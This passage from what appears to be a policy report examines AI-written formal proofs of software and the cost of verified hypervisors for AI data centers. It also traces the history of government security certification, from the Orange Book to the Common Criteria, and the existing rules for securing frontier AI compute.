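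Few people can do formal verification. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, addressed to philanthropists, proposes spending money to increase both the number of experts and the number of critical systems each expert can secure. Its suggestions include an international fellowship that would train many people quickly.

AI should help with the second number by taking over the proof writing. It may not relieve the shortage of experts, because when proofs cost less, more companies will want an expert to choose the property to prove and review the specification.

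### Turning tests into theorems

The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026 from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes the targets as libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. To test a library this way, a programmer writes an entry point, a small program that passes each input to the library. The test fails if the program crashes.

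Such a test already contains a specification, so nobody had to write one from scratch. The change is from some inputs to all of them:

`test: for each input tried, the program exits normally`
`theorem: for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally`

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "exits normally" means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries. They guarantee nothing about library functions that no entry point uses, and a function that returns the wrong answer without crashing still passes.

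The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical binary had 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

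Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. That code is inside the kernel, but it only turns one block of data into another and never accesses a page table or a device.

The price of the AI's work can be estimated roughly. At 10 tokens per line and an assumed $25 per million tokens, writing 180 million lines of proof once would take 1.8 billion tokens and cost $45,000. Claude must also have used tokens on reasoning and failed attempts. If it generated 100 tokens for each token in the final proofs, the total would be $4.5 million, or about $37,000 per library. Keles puts the project's output at a billion lines, which may include drafts that Claude discarded. At seL4's human rate of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years.

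### Limits of the machine model

Anthropic's proofs cover RISC-V programs linked to musl, a small C library. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm with glibc, a larger C library, so the machine code on their computers differs from the code in the proofs. The model also leaves out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at runtime, and hardware that malfunctions.

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have started work on x86, the more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports the first published proof to cover a complete run of a Linux program on x86 with glibc. Zellic and V12 began the project in mid-September and published the result on October 30.

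Leip's comparison of one function illustrates why x86 is harder. `strcmp` checks whether two pieces of text are the same:

| Version of `strcmp` | Instructions | Jumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| musl on RISC-V | 14 | 4 |
| glibc on the tested x86 processor | 316 | 45 |

The glibc version of `strcmp` is longer because it uses instructions that process many characters at once. The proof must cover it because glibc calls it while starting up, before the program's own code runs.

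The Zellic theorem covers single-threaded programs and assumes one specific processor model. It also assumes that the kernel grants every memory request and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. These assumptions are reasonable for an application, but they are a large part of what a kernel proof would have to establish.

### A proof about Signal

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's system of the same name to prove properties of the software library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. One of these properties, forward secrecy, is richer than the absence of crashes. It means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs extend down to unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors.

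People guided one AI agent as it wrote the specifications. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker verified it against the specification people had agreed to. Kleppmann had argued in 2025 that this arrangement suits language models especially well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they make up.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that nobody has to read. A person must still review the specifications and processor description that the proofs rest on, which total about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. Other projects could reuse the processor description, so the next one should have less to review.

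EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified code was a small test program for one-to-one conversations and that it uses only part of the Signal library, so the result does not cover all of Signal.

### Why proof lines are a poor measure

When people wrote the proofs, the number of lines was a rough guide to labor. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 23 lines of proof per line of code for seL4, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives 8 for CompCert. AI-written proofs for cJSON, a small C library that reads the JSON data format, contain more than 1,600 lines per line of code.

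seL4's 2009 proof stops at the C code, while the recent AI-written proofs go down to machine instructions, and one line of C can become many instructions. The 70-fold difference between the proof-to-code ratios of cJSON and seL4 therefore doesn't mean that the cJSON proof was 70 times as hard or that it guarantees more. Anthropic's typical binary needed about 33 lines of proof per instruction, which looks much less extreme.

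The people who wrote the proofs also had different incentives. A person who has to maintain a proof will spend a day finding a general lemma that replaces a hundred repetitive steps, while a model can write out all hundred. That may be the right choice if the lemma takes longer to find and no person will read the result.

The proofs also establish different properties. seL4's proof establishes functional correctness, while Anthropic's library proofs mostly establish that a program doesn't crash. So the proof with far more lines per line of code can establish the weaker property.

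Even the line count is uncertain. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, DeepMind's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million" lines for the Signal work, while the paper on the same work gives 6.5 million. A buyer would learn more from the length of the trusted specification, the time needed to check the proof, and the hours experts spent on it.

### From libraries to Linux

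In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote RAND's report on verification that month, forecast that by the end of 2027 there would be a proof that Linux has no memory errors. A rough calculation suggests that the amount of proof isn't the main obstacle. KVM and the Linux code it relies on come to more than 2 million lines. If each line becomes 5 machine instructions, and each instruction needs 33 lines of proof, the total is about 330 million lines of proof, less than twice what Claude wrote for the libraries.

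The calculation is optimistic because it treats Linux as a very long library. Unlike a library call, which processes its input and finishes, a kernel keeps running while many cores change the same data and devices write to memory. Anthropic's model includes none of this. Each kernel operation may also affect an invariant that thousands of others rely on, so the proof could grow faster than the code.

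*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) gives a sense of how much work it takes to verify a large program. CPython, the program that runs most Python code, has hundreds of thousands of lines of C, plus a large library written in Python. Claude Opus 5.5 copied its functions into Lean one at a time and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. It then proved properties of the copy, and a second agent reviewed the work. After 613,318 lines of Lean, the accepted part covered 16 percent of the program. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the program or corrupt its memory.

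At that rate, all of CPython would take about 3.8 million lines of Lean, which is manageable. But the Lean copies have only been tested against the C code, not proved to match it, and the 16 percent excludes memory bookkeeping, which matters most for a memory-safety proof. Irving's date seems plausible for one fixed configuration of Linux with few drivers, but it would be much harder to meet for all 32 million lines, which keep changing.

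RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology is funding HighVoltage, a smaller test on real kernel code. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the project, a collaboration with the AI company Math, Inc. to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux. The code is part of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, and carries out the handshake in which two computers agree on encryption keys. Verifying it would take almost three person-years at seL4's rate, but the project aims to do it in days or weeks.

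Two teams are pursuing the same goal with different proof assistants. Galois uses Rocq with established tools for C programs, and Math, Inc. uses Lean, where the tools for C are newer. A successful proof would establish that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe. If the teams get stuck, they plan to publish exactly where and why, which would help anyone estimating the cost of a larger project.

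None of this would give Linux guarantees as strong as seL4's. Memory safety suits an old system because it can be proved without specifying what the kernel is meant to do. Proving confidentiality would require specifying exactly what every system call may reveal, across code that was never designed to keep its parts separate. For guarantees that strong, it makes more sense to start from a system designed like seL4. AI reduces the effort of proof in both cases, but it can't make an insecure design provably secure.

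### When the proof is no longer the expensive part

Tolmach and Klaus, like Kleppmann, see specification as the next bottleneck. Their employer sells specification expertise, but the Signal project supports their view, since people stayed involved in the specifications and left the proofs to the agents.

Their article also describes a cheaper way to use the same tools. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude formalize the code of a software kit for building AI agents and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. This doesn't show that the remaining code is correct, but an operator who can't afford a full proof could still find bugs this way.

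Integration may turn out to be harder to automate than specification. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* complains that verified systems are still mostly isolated from one another, and calls for shared infrastructure to connect them. Suppose an operator wanted to combine Zellic's program proof with seL4's kernel proof:

`program proof assumes: nothing outside changes the program's memory`
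`kernel proof gives: nobody changes it without the right capability`

Combining the two proofs would take more work. The program proof is in Lean and the seL4 kernel proof is in Isabelle, and each has its own mathematical description of memory. The program also makes Linux system calls, which seL4 doesn't have, so a software layer between them would have to provide those calls, and that layer would need its own proof. Somebody would also have to state precisely how all these descriptions correspond. A mistake in that statement could leave the machine unprotected even though both proofs are valid.

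Even a finished system may go unused. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as a barrier alongside missing tools and cost, and expects organizational inertia to last for some time. It considers verifying codebases of more than a million lines a high-risk bet, and favors widely used code of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. A kernel or a gateway is well within that limit, but a GPU driver exceeds it.

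### A budget for one inference cluster

Suppose a company runs 1,000 Arm servers with 8 GPUs each and wants a verified hypervisor under all of them. The driver and the serving software would run in confined Linux partitions, as in the design described earlier, and would stay unverified. The budget covers three years and rests on these assumptions:

- A GPU costs $2 an hour, including its share of the server, power and building. The cluster then costs about $140 million a year, or $420 million over the period.
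- A person-year costs $300,000 in the low case and $600,000 in the high case, because the experts are scarce.
- The first proof takes 5 person-years in the low case, which is what SeKVM and CertiKOS took together. In the high case it takes 25, a quarter more than seL4, because it has to cover many cores and the IOMMU.
- The AI's proof writing costs up to $5 million, slightly more than the higher estimate for all of Anthropic's libraries.
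- The company moves to one new generation of processors.
- The verified layer costs between 1 and 5 percent of the GPUs' output, because GPUs sometimes wait for the slower host.

| Item | Low case | Cost | High case | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First proof, people | 5 person-years | $1.5 million | 25 person-years | $15.0 million |
| First proof, AI usage | — | $0.5 million | — | $5.0 million |
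| Keeping the proof current | 3 person-years | $0.9 million | 12 person-years | $7.2 million |
| Moving to new processors | 2 person-years | $0.6 million | 8 person-years | $4.8 million |
| Drivers and serving software | 5 person-years | $1.5 million | 20 person-years | $12.0 million |
| Outside review and red team | 2 person-years | $0.6 million | 6 person-years | $3.6 million |
| Lost GPU output | 1 percent | $4.2 million | 5 percent | $21.0 million |
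| Total | | $9.8 million | | $68.6 million |

The total is 2 percent of the cluster's running cost in the low case and 16 percent in the high case. Lost GPU output is the largest item in both. If the first proof, including the AI usage, cost nothing, the total would fall by only 20 percent in the low case and 29 percent in the high case.

The loss of output is also the least certain figure. Servers whose processors have time to spare might lose almost nothing, and the total would then be between $5.6 million and $47.6 million, with labor on the proof and the drivers as the main costs. Before paying for any proof, the company can measure the loss by building an unverified prototype with the same partitions, running its usual workload for a week and counting the answers.

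A company with ten such clusters could share the engineering among them, which would bring the cost down to between about $5 million and $26 million per cluster. Each cluster would still lose output, and that loss would then make up more than four fifths of the cost. At that scale, making the hypervisor 1 percent faster would be worth more than any saving on the proof.

The gateway from the previous section is much cheaper to verify. seL4 already has the proofs the gateway needs on a single core, so the company would pay mainly for the drivers, a proof of the program that counts bytes, and a review. At three to ten person-years, this work would cost between $0.9 million and $6 million.

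The byte limit could cost far more than that. If each GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second, the cluster produces about 32 megabytes of text a second, and a gateway limited to 1 megabyte a second would let out only 3 percent of it. A cluster serving a public chatbot would then waste nearly all its capacity. Raising the limit to 32 megabytes a second would let all the text out, but a terabyte of weights could then leave in under nine hours. The cheap gateway therefore suits a cluster whose models do most of their work internally, such as writing and testing code, and send out only short results.

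## What earlier government requirements did to the market for secure systems

A company that pays for a verified kernel gets its money back only if customers will pay more for it or a rule makes them buy it. The US government has tried to create that demand since 1983 by evaluating products and telling its agencies what to buy. This led to dozens of certificates for ordinary operating systems but very few systems with proofs, and the first system with proofs sold fewer than 30 units.

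### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. It first paid contractors to build them and then, late in the decade, turned to commercial manufacturers (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). According to *New vistas on info-system security*, the bargain in 1980 was that manufacturers would develop secure operating systems with their own money and the government would evaluate them for free. A manufacturer whose product passed could sell it to the government without further qualification, but was not guaranteed any orders.

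The Defense Department published its evaluation criteria in 1983 and a definitive edition in 1985. Everyone called them the Orange Book, after the cover. They sorted systems into classes, each of which required more than the one below. Adding up Lipner's yearly figures gives 76 evaluations:

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Users control who may read their files | 1 |
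| C2 | Logs of what users do; no old data left in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof that it does, using an approved tool | 4 |

The labels in class B1 worked like classification stamps on paper documents. The system marked each file with a level such as secret, and stopped programs from copying secret data into a file that people with a lower clearance could read. The planners expected manufacturers to start at C2, add labels, and then move on to the higher classes, but few did. The totals even overstate the scheme's success slightly, because they count new versions of the same product separately.

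### A proof of the design

Class A1 required a proof about the system's specification but not about its code:

`A1 requires: the specification obeys the security model`
`A1 does not require: the code meets the specification`

seL4 has both kinds of proof. Drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, with proof down to the source code, but the final version reduced it to a few speculative remarks. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, explain that the tools weren't ready. On one successful project of about 4,000 lines, specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and fewer than 200 people could do such work. At four lines a day, a kernel of 50,000 lines would have occupied one specialist for more than 50 years.

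The theorem-proving researchers Boyer and Moore called the A1 approach a "travesty of mathematical proof", because one team could write the code while another wrote an unrelated specification. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs about code were worthless if the specification was wrong, and that the vendor would be several versions ahead by the time anyone finished them. Experience at the System Development Corporation supported both sides. On an early project, the programmers changed the code without updating the design documents, and the formal team derived its specification from the finished code. On a later project, the company trained both teams together and had the formal team check the programmers' work, which uncovered problems early.

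Even this limited kind of proof was expensive. On one military mail system, the formal tasks for A1 added about 58 percent to the cost of developing the security-critical software.

### What became of the A1 systems

Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications computer, received the first A1 rating in 1985. It sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so the company gave up the formal work and aimed for B3.

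The closest precedent for a verified cloud server is the VAX security kernel, a hypervisor that Digital Equipment Corporation developed for its VAX computers. Digital conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full field tests in late 1989. Digital cancelled the project in 1990, although the tests had gone well and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

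Lipner, who ran the responsible group at Digital and later wrote the history of the Orange Book, made that decision because the market was too small. Some colleagues disagreed. The product was also out of date before it went on sale. The VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive by then, the developers had left out Ethernet to save time, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations.

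Export limits shrank the market further. The State Department restricted foreign sales of operating systems in the top two classes, even to close NATO allies. The government didn't want adversaries to study these systems, and secure computers abroad would have been harder to spy on. But it was also asking manufacturers to invest in these products while blocking many of the sales.

Evaluation was also slow. Blacker, a set of devices for securing the military's Defense Data Network, got its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of examination. It at least had a customer from the start, because it was designed for that network.

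The government often failed to buy the secure systems it had asked for. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an industry participant who said that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which the agencies then "waived, watered down". Each waiver left fewer buyers to share the cost of a proof and an evaluation, so the price of a secure system rose and the next agency had more reason to seek a waiver. *NetTop 8 Years Later* notes that in the 1990s even the national security community could not resist cheap Windows workstations.

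Of all these causes, weak demand seems to have done the most damage. Faster evaluation and looser export rules would have helped, but Honeywell completed its evaluation and still found hardly any customers. The National Academies give a similar account of Multics, an operating system designed for security from the beginning. It earned a B2 rating in 1985 and had loyal users, but its sales were disappointing and its vendor decided to discontinue it.

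### "C2 by '92"

Because so few products had reached the upper classes, the government settled for a lower one. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, a goal known as "C2 by '92."

This time manufacturers responded. Evaluators completed 24 evaluations from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998, including 17 in 1994. Most manufacturers put their standard operating system through a C2 evaluation, so an agency would have had trouble buying a system without one. Manufacturers didn't need to build a special product for a small group of buyers, and a waiver would have saved agencies little.

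One aim of the evaluation program was to make trusted commercial products widely available (Chokhani, 1992). The "C2 by '92" requirement achieved this, though at a low level of security. Logins, file permissions and logs are now standard, but Lipner considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added them without the requirement.

Evaluation did expose some weaknesses. IBM expected its access-control product RACF to reach C2, but it got only C1. People at the time thought this was because new files could contain data from deleted ones, the same kind of leak as the decryption key left in a page of memory. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the system too much, but a competing product included it and passed.

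Much of the other work was paperwork. Evaluators began demanding detailed design documents even for C2 systems, and manufacturers hired people to write documents that their programmers never used. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". In the late 1990s, independent bug hunters found that evaluated products were no more resistant to attack than unevaluated ones.

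### The Common Criteria and the separation kernel

By then several other countries had their own schemes, and manufacturers had to repeat evaluations to sell abroad. The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart in 1999.

The Common Criteria also fixed a flaw in the Orange Book, whose classes tied security features to the strength of the evidence. A small kernel with simple functions and an excellent proof could not reach A1 without all the features required by the lower classes. The Common Criteria separate features from evidence, so a vendor can choose a short list of features and still aim for a high Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL).

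The two highest assurance levels in Common Criteria (2022) are EAL6 and EAL7. At EAL6, the developer supplies a formal model of selected security policies, structured descriptions of the interface and design, and code that is modular and no more complex than necessary. Evaluators check a sample of the developer's test results and try to break the product as a highly capable attacker would. EAL7 adds a formal specification of the interface and a formal high-level design, and evaluators confirm all the developer's test results. According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow purpose. Neither level requires a proof that the code meets its specification, so seL4's 2009 proof goes beyond EAL7 in that respect.

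In 2007 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a protection profile (an official list of requirements for one type of product) for separation kernels, which divide a machine into partitions and control the channels between them. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* describes its INTEGRITY-178 as the first and only operating system certified against that profile, at EAL6+ in 2008. Green Hills Software (2011) announced a second certification in March 2011, the same year the NSA withdrew the profile.

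NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* gives four difficulties as reasons: keeping the assurance up to date, scaling, cost, and complexity on ordinary commercial hardware. The second certificate illustrates the difficulties with updates and hardware. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists it as covering one version of the kernel on one circuit board with a particular PowerPC processor. It expired in November 2014. A customer with a new processor or a corrected kernel would have needed new evidence.

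Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) describes a dispute over how much value the old certificate still had. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which makes the rival kernel PikeOS, said that nobody had maintained the certificate in nine years, so the certified version still had the flaws discovered since then. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this technically correct but irrelevant, because the company gives customers up-to-date evidence for each high-security program. He also pointed out that INTEGRITY-178 had no publicly listed vulnerabilities. That is some evidence of security, but few independent researchers can get access to a military kernel to look for them.

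The NSA still called separation kernels a sound design choice. It objected to certifying a kernel separately from the system around it. An auditor faces much the same problem with a verified kernel and an unverified IOMMU.

### Why the United States moved away from high EALs

Doubts about the evaluations had been growing for years. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) reports that government auditors criticized the US scheme for taking too long and offering no evidence that it made products more secure. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, describes an "arms race" in which vendors had to produce more evidence and laboratories had to read it all.

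The US scheme now relies on protection profiles that specify particular features and how to test them. In 2014 it stated that broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems don't improve security enough to justify their cost. An international agreement the same year further reduced the value of high assurance levels. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, member countries recognize each other's certificates only up to EAL2 or under a shared profile, so a vendor with an EAL7 certificate from one country can't rely on the agreement to have that level accepted in another.

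This policy makes sense for a product like Linux, whose whole design nobody could check anyway, but it works less well for verified systems. atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* says that US evaluations require exact conformance to an approved profile, so a vendor can't add stronger requirements of its own. A company that has proved its hypervisor's isolation would therefore go through the same evaluation under NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2025) as a company that has only tested it, and the certificate would not reflect the proof. Even the INTEGRITY family has adapted, with one edition evaluated as a general-purpose operating system using documents prepared by Acumen Security (2022).

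### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

Aviation regulators use DO-178C, a 2011 standard that specifies what evidence a developer must produce for aircraft software. The amount depends on what a failure could do, from Level A, where it could cause a crash, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal proof in place of some of the tests.

The memory check from the first section shows why that might be attractive. At Level A, tests must exercise every decision in the code, including each condition within it. The faulty one-line check has a single condition, so two tests are enough, one that it accepts and one that it rejects:

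`allowed(990, 10) → true`
`allowed(990, 11) → false`

These two tests achieve full coverage but miss the bug. DO-178C also calls for tests with abnormal inputs, and a good tester might think of one that wraps around. A proof would certainly expose the error, but the developer must justify its assumptions and show that the proof method never reports a false property as true. The developer must also still run some tests on the real hardware.

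Manufacturers comply because regulators won't approve an aircraft without this evidence or an equivalent. The regulator isn't the buyer and gains nothing from a cheaper aircraft, whereas an agency that waived A1 was a buyer exempting itself from its own rule. The software evidence also costs little compared with an airliner, and every competitor has to pay for it.

DO-333 allows developers to keep testing, so it creates demand for proof only where proof is cheaper or better. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs while developing the A380. This modest use of formal methods has lasted because it saves the manufacturer money.

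The arrangement is limited as a model for AI because DO-178C deals with accidents, while attackers deliberately search for inputs that nobody tested. Separate standards, such as DO-326A, deal with attackers, and Aviation Today reported in 2020 that US regulators were still turning their security conditions for large aircraft into general rules. Avionics hardware also changes slowly, so developers can use the same evidence for much longer than the makers of AI servers could.

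### Paying for security that buyers can't see

The Orange Book's planners assumed that customers who needed security would pay for it. But two hypervisors can look identical in a demonstration even if an attacker could escape from only one of them. The economist George Akerlof analyzed this kind of problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose the figures per server are:

| | Strong hypervisor | Weak hypervisor |
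| --- | --- | --- |
| What an informed buyer would pay | $1,000 | $400 |
| What it costs the seller | $800 | $300 |

If half the products on sale are strong and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $700. The seller of the strong product then loses $100 on every server and leaves the market. Knowing that only weak products remain, buyers will pay at most $400. The strong product goes unsold, even though it costs $800 to supply and buyers would pay $1,000 for it if they could identify it.

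Certification can solve this by letting buyers tell the products apart. If it costs $5 million and the seller supplies 100,000 servers, it adds $50 to each, and the strong product still makes a profit. Spread over SCOMP's 30 sales, the same cost would add $167,000 to each. Certification can also fail if it measures the wrong thing, as when Orange Book evaluations assessed documents that nobody used, or if sellers choose and pay the laboratories and so favor lenient ones.

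Machine-checked proofs improve on this because a buyer can rerun the checker instead of waiting years for an evaluator. However, Keles notes that a proof's definitions and hardware model are hard for a person to judge, unlike a bug report from testing, which anyone can examine. AI can now produce "verified" software in bulk, so a careless buyer may again face the problem Akerlof described and pay as much for a weak theorem as for a strong one.

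Liability, by contrast, gives sellers a reason to care about security even when buyers can't see it, because the seller has to pay when the product fails. But it is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. Victims may never learn of the theft, and if they do, they have to show which flaw the thief used. A small vendor also can't pay for a large loss. If a theft costs an AI company $1 billion and the hypervisor's seller has $50 million, the seller risks at most 5 percent of the damage and will invest less in security than the full loss would justify. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals.

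A guaranteed purchase protects the seller from having no customers. Suppose a proof costs $10 million and the seller makes $200 on each server. The seller needs 50,000 sales to break even, so a government commitment to buy that many would cover the cost of the proof. The commitment has to be hard to cancel, or it will fail as the A1 requirements did. But a binding commitment can also tie the buyer to an obsolete product. A binding order in 1981 would probably have saved the VAX security kernel, but it would have left the government with thousands of time-sharing systems that lacked Ethernet.

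### Who sells verified systems, and who pays

Public agencies pay for much of the current work on seL4. Proofcraft acknowledges support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for the security proofs on 64-bit Arm. DARPA is funding work to port the mixed-criticality proof to the same processors. Germany's Cyberagentur is funding the multicore work, which Proofcraft is doing with Kry10, a company that builds products on seL4.

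Public funding makes sense for an open-source kernel because companies have a reason to wait for each other to pay for the proof. Once someone has paid, competitors can use it for free. Amazon avoids this problem with the Nitro Isolation Engine by keeping it inside its own cloud, where it can recover the cost from customers.

Green Hills Software and SYSGO sell their separation kernels, INTEGRITY-178 and PikeOS, mainly where a regulator or military customer demands evidence. Aviation Today lists the F-35 fighter and C-130J transport among the aircraft that use INTEGRITY-178, and the A400M transport among those that use PikeOS. Some older high-security products have also survived. BAE Systems was still selling a descendant of SCOMP in 2014, and Aesec continued to promote GEMSOS, another kernel with an A1 evaluation.

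The newest sellers offer proofs written by AI. Keles says the number of such startups has risen sharply and the early ones are beginning to show economic value. Theorem worked with Anthropic on the open-source libraries, and Harmonic, which started with mathematics, now verifies C programs and hardware designs. Unlike Green Hills, these companies mostly sell verification of other people's code, so a customer doesn't have to switch operating systems.

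Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* concludes that defenders who rely on patching will lose, since attackers can use the same models and need only one bug. Galois has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the alternative, and the Mozilla figures could equally mean that defenders are catching up. But the figures do suggest that customers now have a stronger reason to buy secure systems than Digital's customers had in 1990.

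### What a requirement would probably do

A requirement would increase supply if vendors could meet it with a modest change to what they already sell. Vendors could do that for "C2 by '92" but not for A1. Verified hypervisors for AI servers fall between the two. Amazon already has one in commercial use, and AI has made the first proof much cheaper, so other companies could follow faster than Digital did. Customers are also better able to pay. Under the estimates in the previous section, a customer with one 1,000-server cluster could finance the whole engineering effort, whereas Honeywell couldn't recover its costs from all of SCOMP's buyers.

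A strict rule with an early deadline would more likely produce waivers. Nvidia releases a new generation of data-center GPUs about once a year. If evaluating a server took five years, as Blacker's evaluation did, the server would be several generations old by the time it was approved, and AI companies would have a strong case for an exemption.

Costs per server would rise most for small operators. Suppose the engineering costs $20 million over three years. A company with a million servers would pay $20 per server, while a company with a thousand would pay $20,000 per server, or about 5 percent of what an eight-GPU server costs to run over that time. Small operators could avoid most of this by buying from a shared supplier, but the price would then depend on how many suppliers there were. Only one operating system, made by Green Hills, was ever certified under the separation-kernel profile.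 If the government had made that profile compulsory, Green Hills could have raised its price until a competitor found it worthwhile to spend years on certification.

seL4 would be less of a risk in this respect, because its code and proofs are open and any company may sell a product based on it. The scarce resource would be people who can repair the proofs, and many of them work at or with Proofcraft. A rule that sent every AI company to them at once would mainly raise their fees until others had learned the work.

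If most AI data centers then ran the same verified kernel, a single mistake in its specification or hardware model could expose all of them at once. This danger already exists, since most of them run Linux, which has far more code to attack. Two or three independent verified kernels would be safer but would require repeating much of the work. AI-written proofs make that more practical than it used to be.

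The large cloud companies would probably gain the most, because they have the staff to write proofs and enough servers to spread the cost, and they would help shape the official definition of "verified". A smaller AI company could comply quickly by renting from them, but this would leave a few firms holding more of the world's model weights. Amazon's lead also depends on the rule's wording. If the rule covered GPUs and their connection to memory, the Nitro Isolation Engine would not yet qualify, because its proofs for PCI devices are unfinished.

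## Writing a requirement for AI compute

No public law or rule in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China appears to require formal verification of the system software in an AI data center, though secret defense contracts might. Some rules already require AI companies to protect their models, and a government that wanted formal verification could add it to one of them.

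### The nearest existing rules

The closest US rule, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), works through defense purchasing. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department buys and to make contractors follow it. The law covers model weights, source code and training data. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a neighboring section requires a security policy for all AI used within the department.

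Section 1513 doesn't mention proofs, but it directs the department to draw on the security publications of the standards agency NIST. NIST's main catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, already contains controls for a formal model of the security policy and a proof that the top-level design fits that model, though none of the catalog's standard baselines includes them. The department could therefore cite these controls to require roughly what class A1 of the Orange Book did, but it would need new wording to require a proof about the code.

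Outside defense, US policy is voluntary. A June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency designate "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government early access. Section 3(c) of the order rules out using that section to create mandatory licensing of new AI models. The restriction does not cover data centers, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. But an agency that wanted to require verified kernels would need to find its authority elsewhere. NIST is also writing voluntary security guidance for AI systems.

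King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a July 2026 proposal by Senator Mark Warner to make early government access to frontier models compulsory. By contrast, SC Media reported that the law setting security standards for federal data centers was due to expire on September 30, 2026, with no replacement proposed. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly points out that this law never bound the private companies building most of the new AI capacity.

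The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". The act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must also resist attempts to tamper with them.

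The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. It normally requires an outside assessment for hypervisors. Products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and their makers must supply security updates. A hypervisor with an undiscovered flaw would still meet the rule on known vulnerabilities. The act applies to products that companies place on the market, so it probably doesn't cover a hypervisor like Amazon's, which runs only on the company's own servers.

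The UK has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since 2024, and a bill introduced in November 2025 would require large ones to manage risks and report incidents. China grades computer systems on a five-level scale. The 1999 standard that established the scale requires a formal model of the security policy at levels four and five, much as class B2 did, but does not require any proof about the code.

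### RAND's study of compliance regimes

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records. It concluded that a regime needs a capable authority, clear requirements, independent checks and real consequences, and that weakness in any of these leads to gaps in security.

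The nuclear regulator has the simplest leverage, because a plant can't operate without a license and the regulator can revoke it. The chemical regime set 18 security outcomes and let each facility choose how to achieve them. That suited a varied industry, but the government went more than a decade without updating the program's cybersecurity guidance. The program's legal authority expired in 2023, so nobody can enforce it now.

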